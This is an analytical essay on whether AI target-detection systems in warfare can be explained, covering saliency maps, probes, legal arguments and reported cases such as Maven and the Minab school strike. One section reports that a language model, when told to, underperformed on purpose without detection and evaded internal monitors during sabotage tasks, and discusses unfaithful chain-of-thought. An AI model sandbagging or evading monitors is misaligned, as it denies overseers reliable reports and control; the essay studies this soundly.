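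These checks can miss a serious fault, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) showed in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using pictures with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. Other networks learned from pictures with the watermark on half the cats and half the dogs, or with no watermark. The watermark was a useful clue only for the first group, which learned to rely on it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, that group scored 0.92 on pictures like those it was trained on, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

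The team then ran five attribution methods on all the networks. If the resulting maps reflected what a network had learned, the watermark should have stood out mainly in the first group. It stood out in every group, even for networks trained on images without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while what the network had learned about the watermark accounted for at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a filter that finds edges without using the network.

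If a heat map highlights the checkpoint, the truck detector's engineers may therefore have found the fault they feared, or the map may only be picking out the sharp edges of a striped barrier. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, not including Grad-CAM, on one easy task with default settings. But their result undermines a famous 2019 study in which a heat map appeared to reveal that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but Clark and colleagues' result suggests that the map would have highlighted it even if the classifier had not.

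A more practical use of a heat map is to help an operator notice that a particular mark is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on X-rays. They trained two networks at one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each, on images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false, roughly as might happen with a truck detector on a road with few trucks. For each finding, the researchers measured how concentrated the heat was on the chest and tested whether this helped separate false findings from true ones once the network's own confidence was known.

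The heat-map measure hardly helped. Adding it to an error detector set up at the training hospital never improved the detector by more than 0.011 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence cut this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat cut it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heat was slightly worse than keeping everything. The relation between well-placed heat and correct findings reversed between hospitals, so the measure made the error detector worse in Hanoi.

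Chapagai and colleagues explain convincingly that a confident false alarm arises from strong evidence for the disease, which lies in the chest, just as it does when the patient is ill. If the detector takes a timber lorry for an army truck, the heat will presumably lie on the lorry. For networks of the type described above, the total heat over the whole picture, before the program discards negative values, equals the raw score minus a constant, multiplied by the size of the grid. An operator who sees a high score and a bright map therefore has only one piece of evidence.

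The maps were often badly placed. On 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point lay inside the area doctors had outlined at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the point a radiologist chose. The team tested only one summary of each map and no human readers, so a radiologist might still notice something the summary missed.

Heat maps also don't specify the comparison the user has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights a dog's fur, which may explain why the model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". Heat on the lorry's canvas could likewise explain why the detector chose "vehicle" over "road", when the officer wants to know why it chose "military" over "timber".

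### Counterfactuals and examples

A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the input would alter the output. In principle, according to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), any picture that changes the classification will do, but the closer it is to the original, the better the explanation. The engineers might use an image generator to remove the canvas cover from the timber lorry and change nothing else. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the cover mattered. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that a good counterfactual should ideally change one concept at a time and should not be too subtle. Invisible changes to a few pixels may also flip the classification, as with the patterns an enemy might use against the detector, but the engineers would learn nothing about lorries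 from them.

Engineers can easily do part of the faithfulness test by running the altered picture through the same detector and reading the score. It is harder to be sure that the generator changed only the cover. If it also softened the shadow under the lorry, that change may have lowered the score. A single counterfactual also leaves out other changes that might lower the score just as much, such as moving the lorry away from a checkpoint.

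Counterfactuals are more useful for forecasting than heat maps because engineers can repeat the change on other images. Suppose they add a canvas cover to pictures of 500 uncovered civilian lorries that the detector ignored, and it now marks 200 of them. That is evidence of a general weakness and gives a rate for it, so the engineers can warn users before harvest time, when farmers cover their loads. The explanation has in effect become a test and, like any test, it covers only the lorries in the sample and the changes somebody thought of.

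Example-based explanations show the user pictures from the training set, which might be those the network represents most similarly to the timber lorry, or those whose removal would change its score most. If all the pictures show covered army trucks at the same checkpoint, the engineers have a strong hint, but they still have to guess which shared feature mattered. To test whether the explanation is faithful, they can remove those pictures, retrain the network and see whether the score drops, but retraining takes a lot of computation.

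Examples may help people predict what a model will do. Turek describes work by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare in which a program chose examples to teach radiologists why a model did or did not find a collapsed lung in an X-ray. The radiologists could then predict the model's answer better than they could predict whether the lung had collapsed. They may still have had trouble telling when the model was wrong.

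### Probing inside the network

With access to the network's internal numbers, engineers can ask what information it holds. For each picture, a given layer produces a list of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on. The engineers take 1,000 pictures with a checkpoint and 1,000 without, and train a small model, called a probe, on these lists:

probe score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c

If the probe can correctly predict from new lists whether a checkpoint was in the picture, the layer contains that information. But the detector may not use it, since a network can encode many things that don't affect its output.

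To find out whether the detector relies on checkpoints, the engineers have to alter its calculation. The weights v₁, v₂ and so on define a direction in the space of possible values of h. The engineers remove the part of h that lies along that direction, let the network finish its calculation, and compare the truck scores. If the scores fall much further than when they remove a random direction, the detector probably relies on checkpoints, or on something that usually appears with them, such as a stretch of concrete. The engineers can do this for thousands of pictures at once, so probing is a better guide to the next output than a heat map of one lorry. But it finds only what they thought to look for, and a buyer who receives the detector as a finished product may be unable to do it.

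### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

DARPA ran the largest effort to answer this question. It conceived its explainable AI program in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The aim was to help users understand and manage AI systems, and trust them only as far as the systems deserved. The research teams worked on readable models, surrogates, and neural networks that would learn more explainable features. About 12,700 people took part in their user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision. In one study, described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), people played a version of the strategy game StarCraft 2 alone, then with AI helpers, and then with the helpers again after seeing explanations of the helpers' behaviour. The players could choose when to use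 the helpers, so they had good reason to learn what the helpers were bad at.

According to Turek's slides, people preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough, and helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. They could also make performance worse, because interpreting them takes effort. An operator with 40 boxes to check has little attention to spare for that. The slides give no effect sizes.

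The programme also produced some useful tools. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, helped people find classifiers that an attacker had tampered with during training. As of September 2020, a person using it did better than the automated systems alone. Another technique, built on explanation methods, compared the evidence behind a classification with the evidence from training, and raised accuracy on similar-looking aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. This is slight evidence against the idea that explanation always reduces accuracy, though the network itself stayed opaque.

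A bad explanation can leave people less able to predict a model's decisions than no explanation at all. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones. Some saw explanations, others saw none, and a third group saw maps that simply marked whatever was visually striking in the picture. The third group predicted less accurately than the people who saw no explanation. This is worrying because real attribution maps looked much like edge detection in the watermark experiment, so an operator might be better off with the score alone.

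*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports mixed results from other studies. In one, causal explanations helped people recognise when the AI was unreliable. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than mistakes in text. People were doubly misled when both the picture and the text were wrong, but questioned the AI when the two conflicted. Teams of people and AI often did better than people alone but no better than the AI alone. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not make up for the harm done by a biased model.

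User satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), after a survey about pictures of animals, concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough. There is little direct evidence about detectors like the one on the drone. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) asked people to find the weaknesses of object detectors, but it was an exploratory study with six users, five of whom had advanced or expert knowledge of machine learning. An army would learn more by giving its own operators a few hundred cases with known answers, half of them with explanations, and counting the false marks they let through in each half.

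### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent preparing a target file on the truck might write in its chain of thought that the vehicle has a canvas cover, left an army depot at dawn and does not appear in the hospital's records. This text reads like an analyst's notes, and it is the only method here that gives a plain-language explanation without extra tools. But the model produces it the same way as any other text, and it is not guaranteed to list what determined the answer.

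Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what led to its answer by planting a cue. For example, they might add to the prompt that a senior officer believes a truck is military. If the model's assessment then changes from "civilian" to "military", but its reasoning mentions only the truck's canvas cover, the reasoning is unfaithful. It is hard to give a model a single faithfulness score because the results vary with where and how the cue appears, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) indicates. They also vary with the method used to judge the reasoning, which is the subject of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). A model's reasoning may also differ from its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this in models whose weights anyone can download.

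By late 2026 there was more reason for caution. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder for people, or programs working for them, to tell what the model is doing from its chain of thought. Gizmodo quotes Astra's safety card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

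OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Nobody would tell an agent to deceive the officer who reads its target files, so the evasion tests do not show that the reasons it ordinarily gives are false. But they weaken the assumption that a model with a bad reason would write it down. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

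The text may also become less informative for technical reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

An officer can still use the chain of thought for leads. If the text gives a registration number that belongs to the hospital, that is a reason to stop, whether or not the number influenced the answer. If the text contains no such warning, that is much weaker evidence that the target is sound. The officer can also check each stated fact against its source, such as the depot's gate camera or the hospital's vehicle list. These checks test whether the vehicle is a military truck, but they don't show why the model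 called it one.

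## Must a commander know why the system marked a target?

No treaty says whether a commander must know why a system marked a target, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about it. If the law required this, commanders could rarely act on the truck detector's marks, because even its engineers usually can't explain them. If the law requires only that commanders foresee the effects of their attacks, good tests may be enough. On balance, a commander needs good reasons to believe that a marked vehicle is a military truck, but doesn't need to know how the detector identified it. Tests can supply those reasons only if someone can check the detector's results, and only for conditions like those tested.

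Experts are drafting a manual on the international law of AI in warfare in a project running from 2025 to 2027, according to *Jonathan Kwik*, a Völkerrechtsblog profile of one of the drafters. Such manuals don't bind states, but military lawyers often consult them.

### The argument for a duty to understand

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues for more explainable targeting systems in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). His reasoning, step by step, is roughly this:

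1. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and must keep checking both.
2. A commander who bases these judgements on a system's output must know which facts the output rests on and how the system weighed them.
3. With a black-box system, nobody knows this.
4. A commander who relies on such an output has therefore not made the judgements that the law requires.

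Sullivan doesn't say that every such attack is unlawful, but that conclusion follows from his argument. He supports the need for reasons by pointing to other areas of law, where police officers have to state their evidence for an arrest and judges write long opinions to justify their rulings. In humanitarian law, whether an attack was lawful often depends on whether the commander's explanation of it is true.

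Sullivan thinks AI is most promising for distinction, at least when status alone decides whether a target may be attacked, as with a tank. It is less promising for judging civilians, who lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. He quotes a US Navy handbook that doesn't define direct participation but tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. Suppose software flags a farmer who has driven towards the front three nights in a row. He may be delivering ammunition or fetching his parents. An officer who doesn't know whether the software relied on the trips, the farmer's phone calls or a cousin in the militia can hardly make an honest determination about him.

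Proportionality is harder still because, although software may estimate civilian deaths well, the military advantage of a strike changes with the plan. A bridge that matters on Monday may be worthless once the army has crossed it. Sullivan quotes Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If a system labels a strike "proportionate", the commander can't tell what value it assigned to the bridge, or whether its data included the crossing.

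Precautions include a duty of "constant care" to spare civilians, which lawyers have interpreted as requiring awareness of the situation at all times. Suppose the detector marked a lorry mainly because two army trucks were driving in front of it. If the trucks turn off, the evidence against the lorry weakens, but an operator who doesn't know what the mark depended on has no reason to reconsider it.

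Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge that no rule of humanitarian law explicitly bans opaque weapons, but they conclude that using fully opaque AI could violate the law because its behavior may be unforeseeable. They cite lawyers who consider a weapon unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably, which is hard to rule out for an opaque model. "Fully opaque" excludes what some writers call weak black boxes, in which engineers can at least roughly rank which inputs matter most. Kwik and Van Engers's article deals with weapons, not with software that only advises.

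### The argument that foresight is enough

Few people on either side deny that commanders must judge these matters themselves, and it is mostly true that nobody can follow a large neural network's calculations. The two sides disagree about whether commanders need to know the system's reasons to make that judgement. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that they usually don't. An officer can lawfully use an anti-radar missile without being able to explain its choices if they know when it will work properly and when it won't, and act accordingly. Wood thinks the same can be true of a learned system.

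Wood answers the worry about unpredictability with an example from Holland Michel's UNIDIR study, a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can say beforehand what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of a soldier sent in to map them. In his view, the useful question is whether people can predict what the system will do if it meets a particular situation.

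Wood also doubts that explanations would reach commanders in time to be useful. If nobody watches a munition in flight, nobody can read its explanations until afterwards. Before launch, the only possible explanation would be a list of everything that might influence the munition, which would be either incomplete or too long to use. An operator who is watching has only seconds to decide, which is too little time for a long explanation, and a short one may leave out whatever misled the system. Explanations may even make things worse if an army concludes that anyone can run an explainable system and stops training specialists.

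Wood's main historical case is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system was explainable in principle. Wood attributes the mistake to overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units. The case shows that disasters can happen even when a system is explainable. It is weaker evidence that understanding doesn't matter, because a crew that better understood its displays might have had doubts.

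Wood's argument depends on the generous assumptions that armies act in good faith, set their systems to miss targets rather than mark civilians, test hard for situations likely to cause mistakes, and deploy systems that don't learn during use. A month of tests in steady weather would not meet these conditions. Wood still thinks designers and the engineers who investigate faults should have as much explanation as possible.

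Kwik and Van Engers are closer to Wood on this than their conclusion suggests. They think it unrealistic to expect a commander to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake, and ask only for a "reasonable understanding" of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand. The main difference is that they want states to build in some interpretability beforehand as a matter of law, so that engineers can find weaknesses and pass them on. They cite a Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its operators did not know about its weaknesses because its developers had not paid enough attention to finding them.

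### Reasons for the mark and reasons for the strike

The two sides are partly discussing different questions, because "knowing why" can mean knowing why the detector marked the lorry or knowing why the lorry is a lawful target. In a case Wood and Rebera describe, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a member of the security services sees on video that the person has no weapon. The viewer may never learn what misled the system but has good reasons not to act. Similarly, an officer who can see an army number plate and a load of shells on a lorry has good reasons to strike it, whatever the detector responded to.

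The disagreement matters when the mark is the only evidence. Suppose tests showed that 98 of every 100 marks on this road were right. That gives a commander reason to believe a marked vehicle is a truck, and the commander can assess that reason by reading the test report. But the same reason applies equally to every marked vehicle. Compare an officer who has no detector but learns from intelligence that 98 of every 100 vehicles on the road this morning are army trucks, and who fires at the next one without looking. His chance of being right is the same, but he has done nothing to verify this target, and article 57 requires verification.

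The detector's mark is better evidence because it normally depends on the vehicle, so a bus on the same road would probably not have been marked. This advantage disappears if the detector marks whatever stops beside the checkpoint. Its error rate may still look low, because mostly army trucks stop there. But the commander then unknowingly has no better evidence than the officer who fired without looking.

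So besides an error rate, the commander needs some assurance that the mark depends on the vehicle and not on its surroundings. Engineers can provide this without examining the network's internal workings, by testing the system on civilian lorries parked at the checkpoint and army trucks filmed elsewhere. Kwik and Van Engers mention a similar standard, which is to understand how a system's outputs vary with its inputs. This standard demands more than a good average error rate but less than Sullivan does.

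Tests cannot show how often a label such as "proportionate" is wrong, because that requires cases with known answers, and no list records how much military advantage justifies a given number of deaths. Testers can check a model's estimate of how many people are near the road by counting them, but they cannot check its judgment that the number is acceptable. Sullivan's objection therefore succeeds against a commander who simply adopts that judgment.

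### Informants, dogs and sensors

Commanders also act on human judgements that nobody has explained to them. A War on the Rocks article describes how General Sherman doubted Ulysses Grant's unconventional plan to take Vicksburg in the American Civil War but carried out his part anyway, and the city fell. The article suggests that advanced AI may put commanders in a similar position.

Informants are a closer comparison with the detector. If a villager reports that a lorry is carrying shells, an officer can ask how he knows. "I helped load it" is much better evidence than "my cousin says so", and if the villager gives the second answer, the officer can question the cousin. The detector's operator can film the lorry again from another side, but gets only another score. A language model will answer questions, but its explanation may not match what produced its answer. Kwik and Van Engers note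 that people often can't explain their skills either, such as riding a bicycle, and an experienced analyst may recognise an army truck without being able to say how. But the officer can still find out whether the analyst had a clear view, and the villager's answers can reveal that he was guessing.

People's mistakes are also familiar. A tired sentry may see movement where there is none, and an informant may invent a weapons store to settle a quarrel with a neighbour. Boothby thinks the important difference is that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's mistakes, while with AI it may be impossible to find out what went wrong in time, or at all. The difference is partly due to experience, since operators have learned to expect trouble with timber lorries. But a learned detector can also fail on a pattern that no person would notice, and experience with people does not help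 predict such failures.

The comparison with informants does not always favour the human. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to separate performance trust, which concerns capability and reliability, from moral trust, which concerns sincerity and ethics. An informant has to earn both kinds. The officer needn't ask whether a detector has a grudge against the farmer, because it has no motives, though the enemy may be trying to fool it. Wood adds that a system may find enemy vehicles reliably without taking account of the civilians beside them. This kind of reliability helps with distinction but is not evidence about proportionality.

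Wood prefers to compare opaque systems with animals, and suggests that soldiers should be their "handlers" rather than their users. No one can see how a combat dog thinks, but its handler learns when it is dependable and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy. One means that Buddy has found food and is trying to reach it before Wood can stop him, so Wood has to put him on the lead at once in case the food is poisonous. A stranger couldn't tell the six kinds apart, and a written guide would hardly help. An animal psychologist might understand dogs better than Wood and still predict Buddy less well. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than explanation, so each system, or small group of linked systems, should have its own handler.

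Becoming that familiar with a dog takes time, but the dog remains the same animal. Engineers may retrain the truck detector every two weeks, and what a handler learned about the old version may be wrong for the new one. The army may also have 500 copies of the detector, too many for handlers to know each one well, although what they learn about one copy should apply to the rest. Wood admits that animals are an imperfect model and offers them only as a starting point.

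What people do with the animal's signal also matters. When a mine-detection dog sits down, a person probes the ground carefully, so a false alarm wastes an hour's work. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug dog's alert can justify searching a vehicle if the dog has done well in proper tests or training, unless other evidence casts doubt on it. The ruling is good evidence that courts can accept tested reliability without an explanation of how the detection works, but a search gives the police a chance to discover the mistake, while a drone strike on a farmer's lorry gives nobody that chance.

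Sensors seem to be the easiest comparison for Wood's side, since few officers could explain how a thermal camera works. But the officer can rely on the engineers who built the camera, who understand it well enough to predict that warm rain will make a truck harder to see. No expert understands what the truck detector responds to, so the officer has to rely on tests.

Of all these sources, only people can be held responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes states' position that accountability cannot pass to machines. Dogs and cameras can't be held accountable either, and commanders still use them lawfully, so this cannot be a reason to forbid reliance on the detector. But an informant who could lose his pay or his freedom for lying has a reason to be careful, and an officer can take that into account. The threat of punishment can't make a detector more careful, so any such pressure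 has to fall on its maker, for instance through the contract.

### Can an unexplained process be discriminating?

The first of Boothby's ten questions in *AI, the Box, and the Black* is whether an AI process can count as discriminating, meaning that it satisfies the ban on indiscriminate attacks, if nobody can explain its outcome. He doesn't answer it directly. When he restates it in the terms of the US military's law of war manual, he asks instead about a process whose outcome nobody can *predict*, and whose compliance with proportionality nobody can establish reliably enough. That changes the question, because an outcome can be predictable even if nobody can explain it, as the detector's mistakes on that road were after the month of tests.

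In the Martić case, the judges applied the ban on indiscriminate attacks by looking at the rocket's range and spread. On that approach, a system can be discriminating even if no one can explain how it works, provided it tells military trucks from civilian vehicles well enough in the conditions of the attack. Boothby also worries that a system may pass its tests by reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons. That is a reason to doubt the tests, but it doesn't make discrimination impossible.

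He expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree, and suggests that they set a threshold in national policy for each kind of use, which reviewers would then apply. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten, and ordinary uses of force a high or very high score. No opaque system could earn a ten, because its testers can never rule out unexpected behavior. The proposal would therefore keep such systems out of the gravest decisions, but whether they could be used for others would depend on arguments over the numbers.

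Boothby also asks whether an officer's decision is tainted if it relies on advice nobody can explain. He places much of the burden on the state, arguing that commanders may assume the systems issued to them are lawful if they keep within the limits in the legal review and the instructions for use. This seems right about the system but not about the target, because an officer with every reason to trust the detector in general must still verify that a particular lorry is a lawful target.

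Boothby's demands on testers are the hardest to meet. He wants them to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system perform badly, and to check that it will reliably warn its operator when it isn't working as designed. Nobody has such a list for the truck detector, so the requirement, taken literally, would rule it out. In practice, states would probably accept a list of known weaknesses and keep adding to it. Boothby expects a state fighting for its survival to pursue such systems vigorously in any case, and he may well be right, but that wouldn't make them lawful.

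### More reasons where there are fewer tests

Many disagreements shrink if the need for other reasons depends on how good the tests are. Some arithmetic shows how this could work. The odds that a marked vehicle is a truck are

odds after the mark = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

On the test road, 200 of 1,000 vehicles were army trucks, so the odds that a vehicle is a truck are 1 to 4 before the system marks it. The detector finds 97% of the trucks. The table uses the highest false-positive rate that is still plausible after a test with no false positives. The last column shows how strong separate evidence would have to be to raise the chance that a marked vehicle is a truck to 99%. That level is only an illustration, because the law sets none.

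| Civilian vehicles tested in similar conditions, none marked | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Chance that a marked vehicle is a truck, at that rate | Separate evidence needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.6% | None |
| 300 | 1% | 96% | 4 times likelier if it is a truck |
| 30 | 10% | 71% | About 40 times likelier |
| None | Unknown | 20%, as before the mark | About 400 times likelier |

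If the system has completed 300 trials without an error, a moderately good second source is enough, such as an informant whose reports are usually right. On an untested road in a snowstorm, the commander should in effect ignore the mark and identify the vehicle by other means. The second source must not depend on the same video the system used.

An explanation of the mark would not replace the second source, because it describes the detector and not the lorry. It is useful for showing which row of the table applies. If engineers know that the detector relies on canvas covers, an officer can see that 3,000 summer trials are a poor guide to its performance once snow has covered the canvas.

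Others have reached versions of this middle view without the numbers. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) suggests that a commander can develop "functional confidence" in a system and then delegate to it within set limits, such as mission parameters and risk thresholds. Kwik and Van Engers returned to the subject in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), which, according to the Asser Institute (2024), derives from humanitarian law a general guideline for how decision-makers should balance performance and explainability.

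Wood and Rebera start from a presumption against using opaque systems. They make an exception when a system would clearly improve matters, especially when a commander would otherwise run out of judgement. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their example, a commander watches an enemy mobilise on a large scale. She can cope for now, but not if the enemy opens another front. She might then hand over one narrow task, such as launching interceptors when preset conditions are met, and save her judgement for the rest. The less she understands a system, the tighter the limits should be on where and when it operates, and she shouldn't use it if she lacks even a minimal understanding of it.

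This rule is sensible, but the way they apply it raises two difficulties. They imagine a meter of judgement that runs from 100 to 0, and say that a commander who delegates tasks properly should end the day close to 0. If the enemy then attacks at night, she has little judgement left to check the system. They also call her assessment of her own limits highly subjective, whereas a court would ask what a reasonable commander in her position would have done. A record of the test results she read and the limits she set would help her more in court than evidence of how tired she was.

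### Where the verdicts differ

Both sides would allow a strike in daylight with a clear picture of an army truck, and neither would allow a strike in snow that relied on a detector nobody had tested in snow. They disagree about a strike at night when the thermal image shows only a warm oblong, the detector scores it at 0.95, and there is no other source. Testers have run the detector at night on this road, at this threshold, and it marked none of the 3,000 civilian vehicles that passed. On Sullivan's reasoning, the commander cannot verify the target, because nobody can examine the only evidence. On Wood's, the strike is acceptable if the detector's handlers know how it behaves in the dark. Wood's answer is more convincing here, provided that someone has checked that the mark depends on the vehicle and that the tests included enough ambulances.

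The case of the farmer who drove to the front three nights in a row is different. Tests could support a strike on him only if the army had run the software on many people whose true role it later learned, and it will seldom have such records. Both sides would therefore usually oppose the strike. If an army did have the records, and the software had been right about 95 people in 100, Wood's argument would seem to allow the strike, unless he asked for better odds. Sullivan's argument would still rule it out, and it is strongest here. A civilian loses protection because of something he is doing, so an army that cannot say what this farmer is doing cannot show that he has lost it.

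A duty to understand is hardest to defend when the opaque system makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one detector uses readable rules and wrongly marks 100 of every 10,000 civilian vehicles, while another is opaque and wrongly marks ten. A duty to understand favours the readable detector, although it puts 90 more vehicles in every 10,000 at risk. The duty to choose methods that minimise civilian harm favours the opaque one. In an interview about the Asser Institute's work, Stories of Purpose quotes the objection that speed and accuracy are tactical goals, not humanitarian ones. The objection is fair about speed, but wrongly marking fewer civilians is a humanitarian gain. Kwik and Van Engers concede that better performance might save more lives, but hold that a state may not give up all interpretability to get it.

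If both figures come from the road where the army will fight, the opaque detector is hard to reject. On a new road, neither figure may hold, but an officer can read the other detector's rules and predict some of its mistakes. If it marks any long vehicle with three axles that follows two others like it, the officer can foresee that it will mark the third of three timber lorries driving to the sawmill together.

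## What does a commander foresee when approving a machine's recommendations?

When the truck detector merely recommends targets, the commander can foresee more than its error rate only if somebody checks the marked vehicle in a way that could reveal a mistake. The check adds nothing if the officer would approve a timber lorry as readily as an army truck. Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that people have underestimated how strongly decision-support software shapes decisions, because many assume that a person will correct its mistakes and that they therefore matter less than mistakes in autonomous weapons.

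### What armies acknowledge and what others report

Israel's army acknowledges using a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 the army's website described the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. The system gives an intelligence analyst a recommendation, and the stated goal is for it to match the analyst's own identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. A complete match would be an excellent result if analysts reached their conclusions separately, but analysts who see the recommendation first may match it by deferring to it.

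The evidence on Lavender, a system that marks people, is weaker, and the army disputes it. Yuval Abraham described the system in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of several hundred cases had found about 10% were wrong. Abraham also reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often only to confirm that the target was male. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) summarises his reporting, and the organisation was still relying on it in June 2026. The army replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. A database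 that also scores people could fit parts of both accounts, but a 20-second look cannot be an independent examination.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which covers the Middle East, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly while people decided what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

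Information about Maven's role in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, comes largely from press reports. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Iran's envoy repeated this at the UN Security Council on 24 November and added that the systems had supplied strike coordinates. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) records that he cited published reports, so his speech is not independent confirmation. By contrast, Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes a senator who saw "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting, though she wanted to know for certain. Her remark is hard to reconcile with Centcom's account.

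Figures on accuracy are scarce. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 data showing that Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg reported at the time that these figures were for recognising tanks, and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30% or below in snow. The data are too old to describe the system Centcom used in 2026.

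### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an official still described the investigation as ongoing in October 2026, although others said it had been nearly complete for months. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reported in July that investigators had given Centcom their findings in April. An official blamed the later delay on failures going back years.

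Much of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg and other outlets. The school stands on land that once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures later showed walls between the two, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but, according to The New Indian Express, recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

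Bloomberg's sources attributed the failure partly to the software, saying that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said at a conference that he believes a human made the final call, but this was his opinion and not the finding of an inquiry. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blame only people.

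These accounts conflict less than the headlines do. If the database entry was wrong, people made the original mistake, years before the strike. The software matters because of what its users assumed about it. According to Bloomberg, they thought it would catch outdated entries, while its maker thought others were responsible for that. An officer who approved the target on the users' assumption would have foreseen a strike on a military building, with few if any children nearby. A recent picture of the site could have corrected that expectation before the launch.

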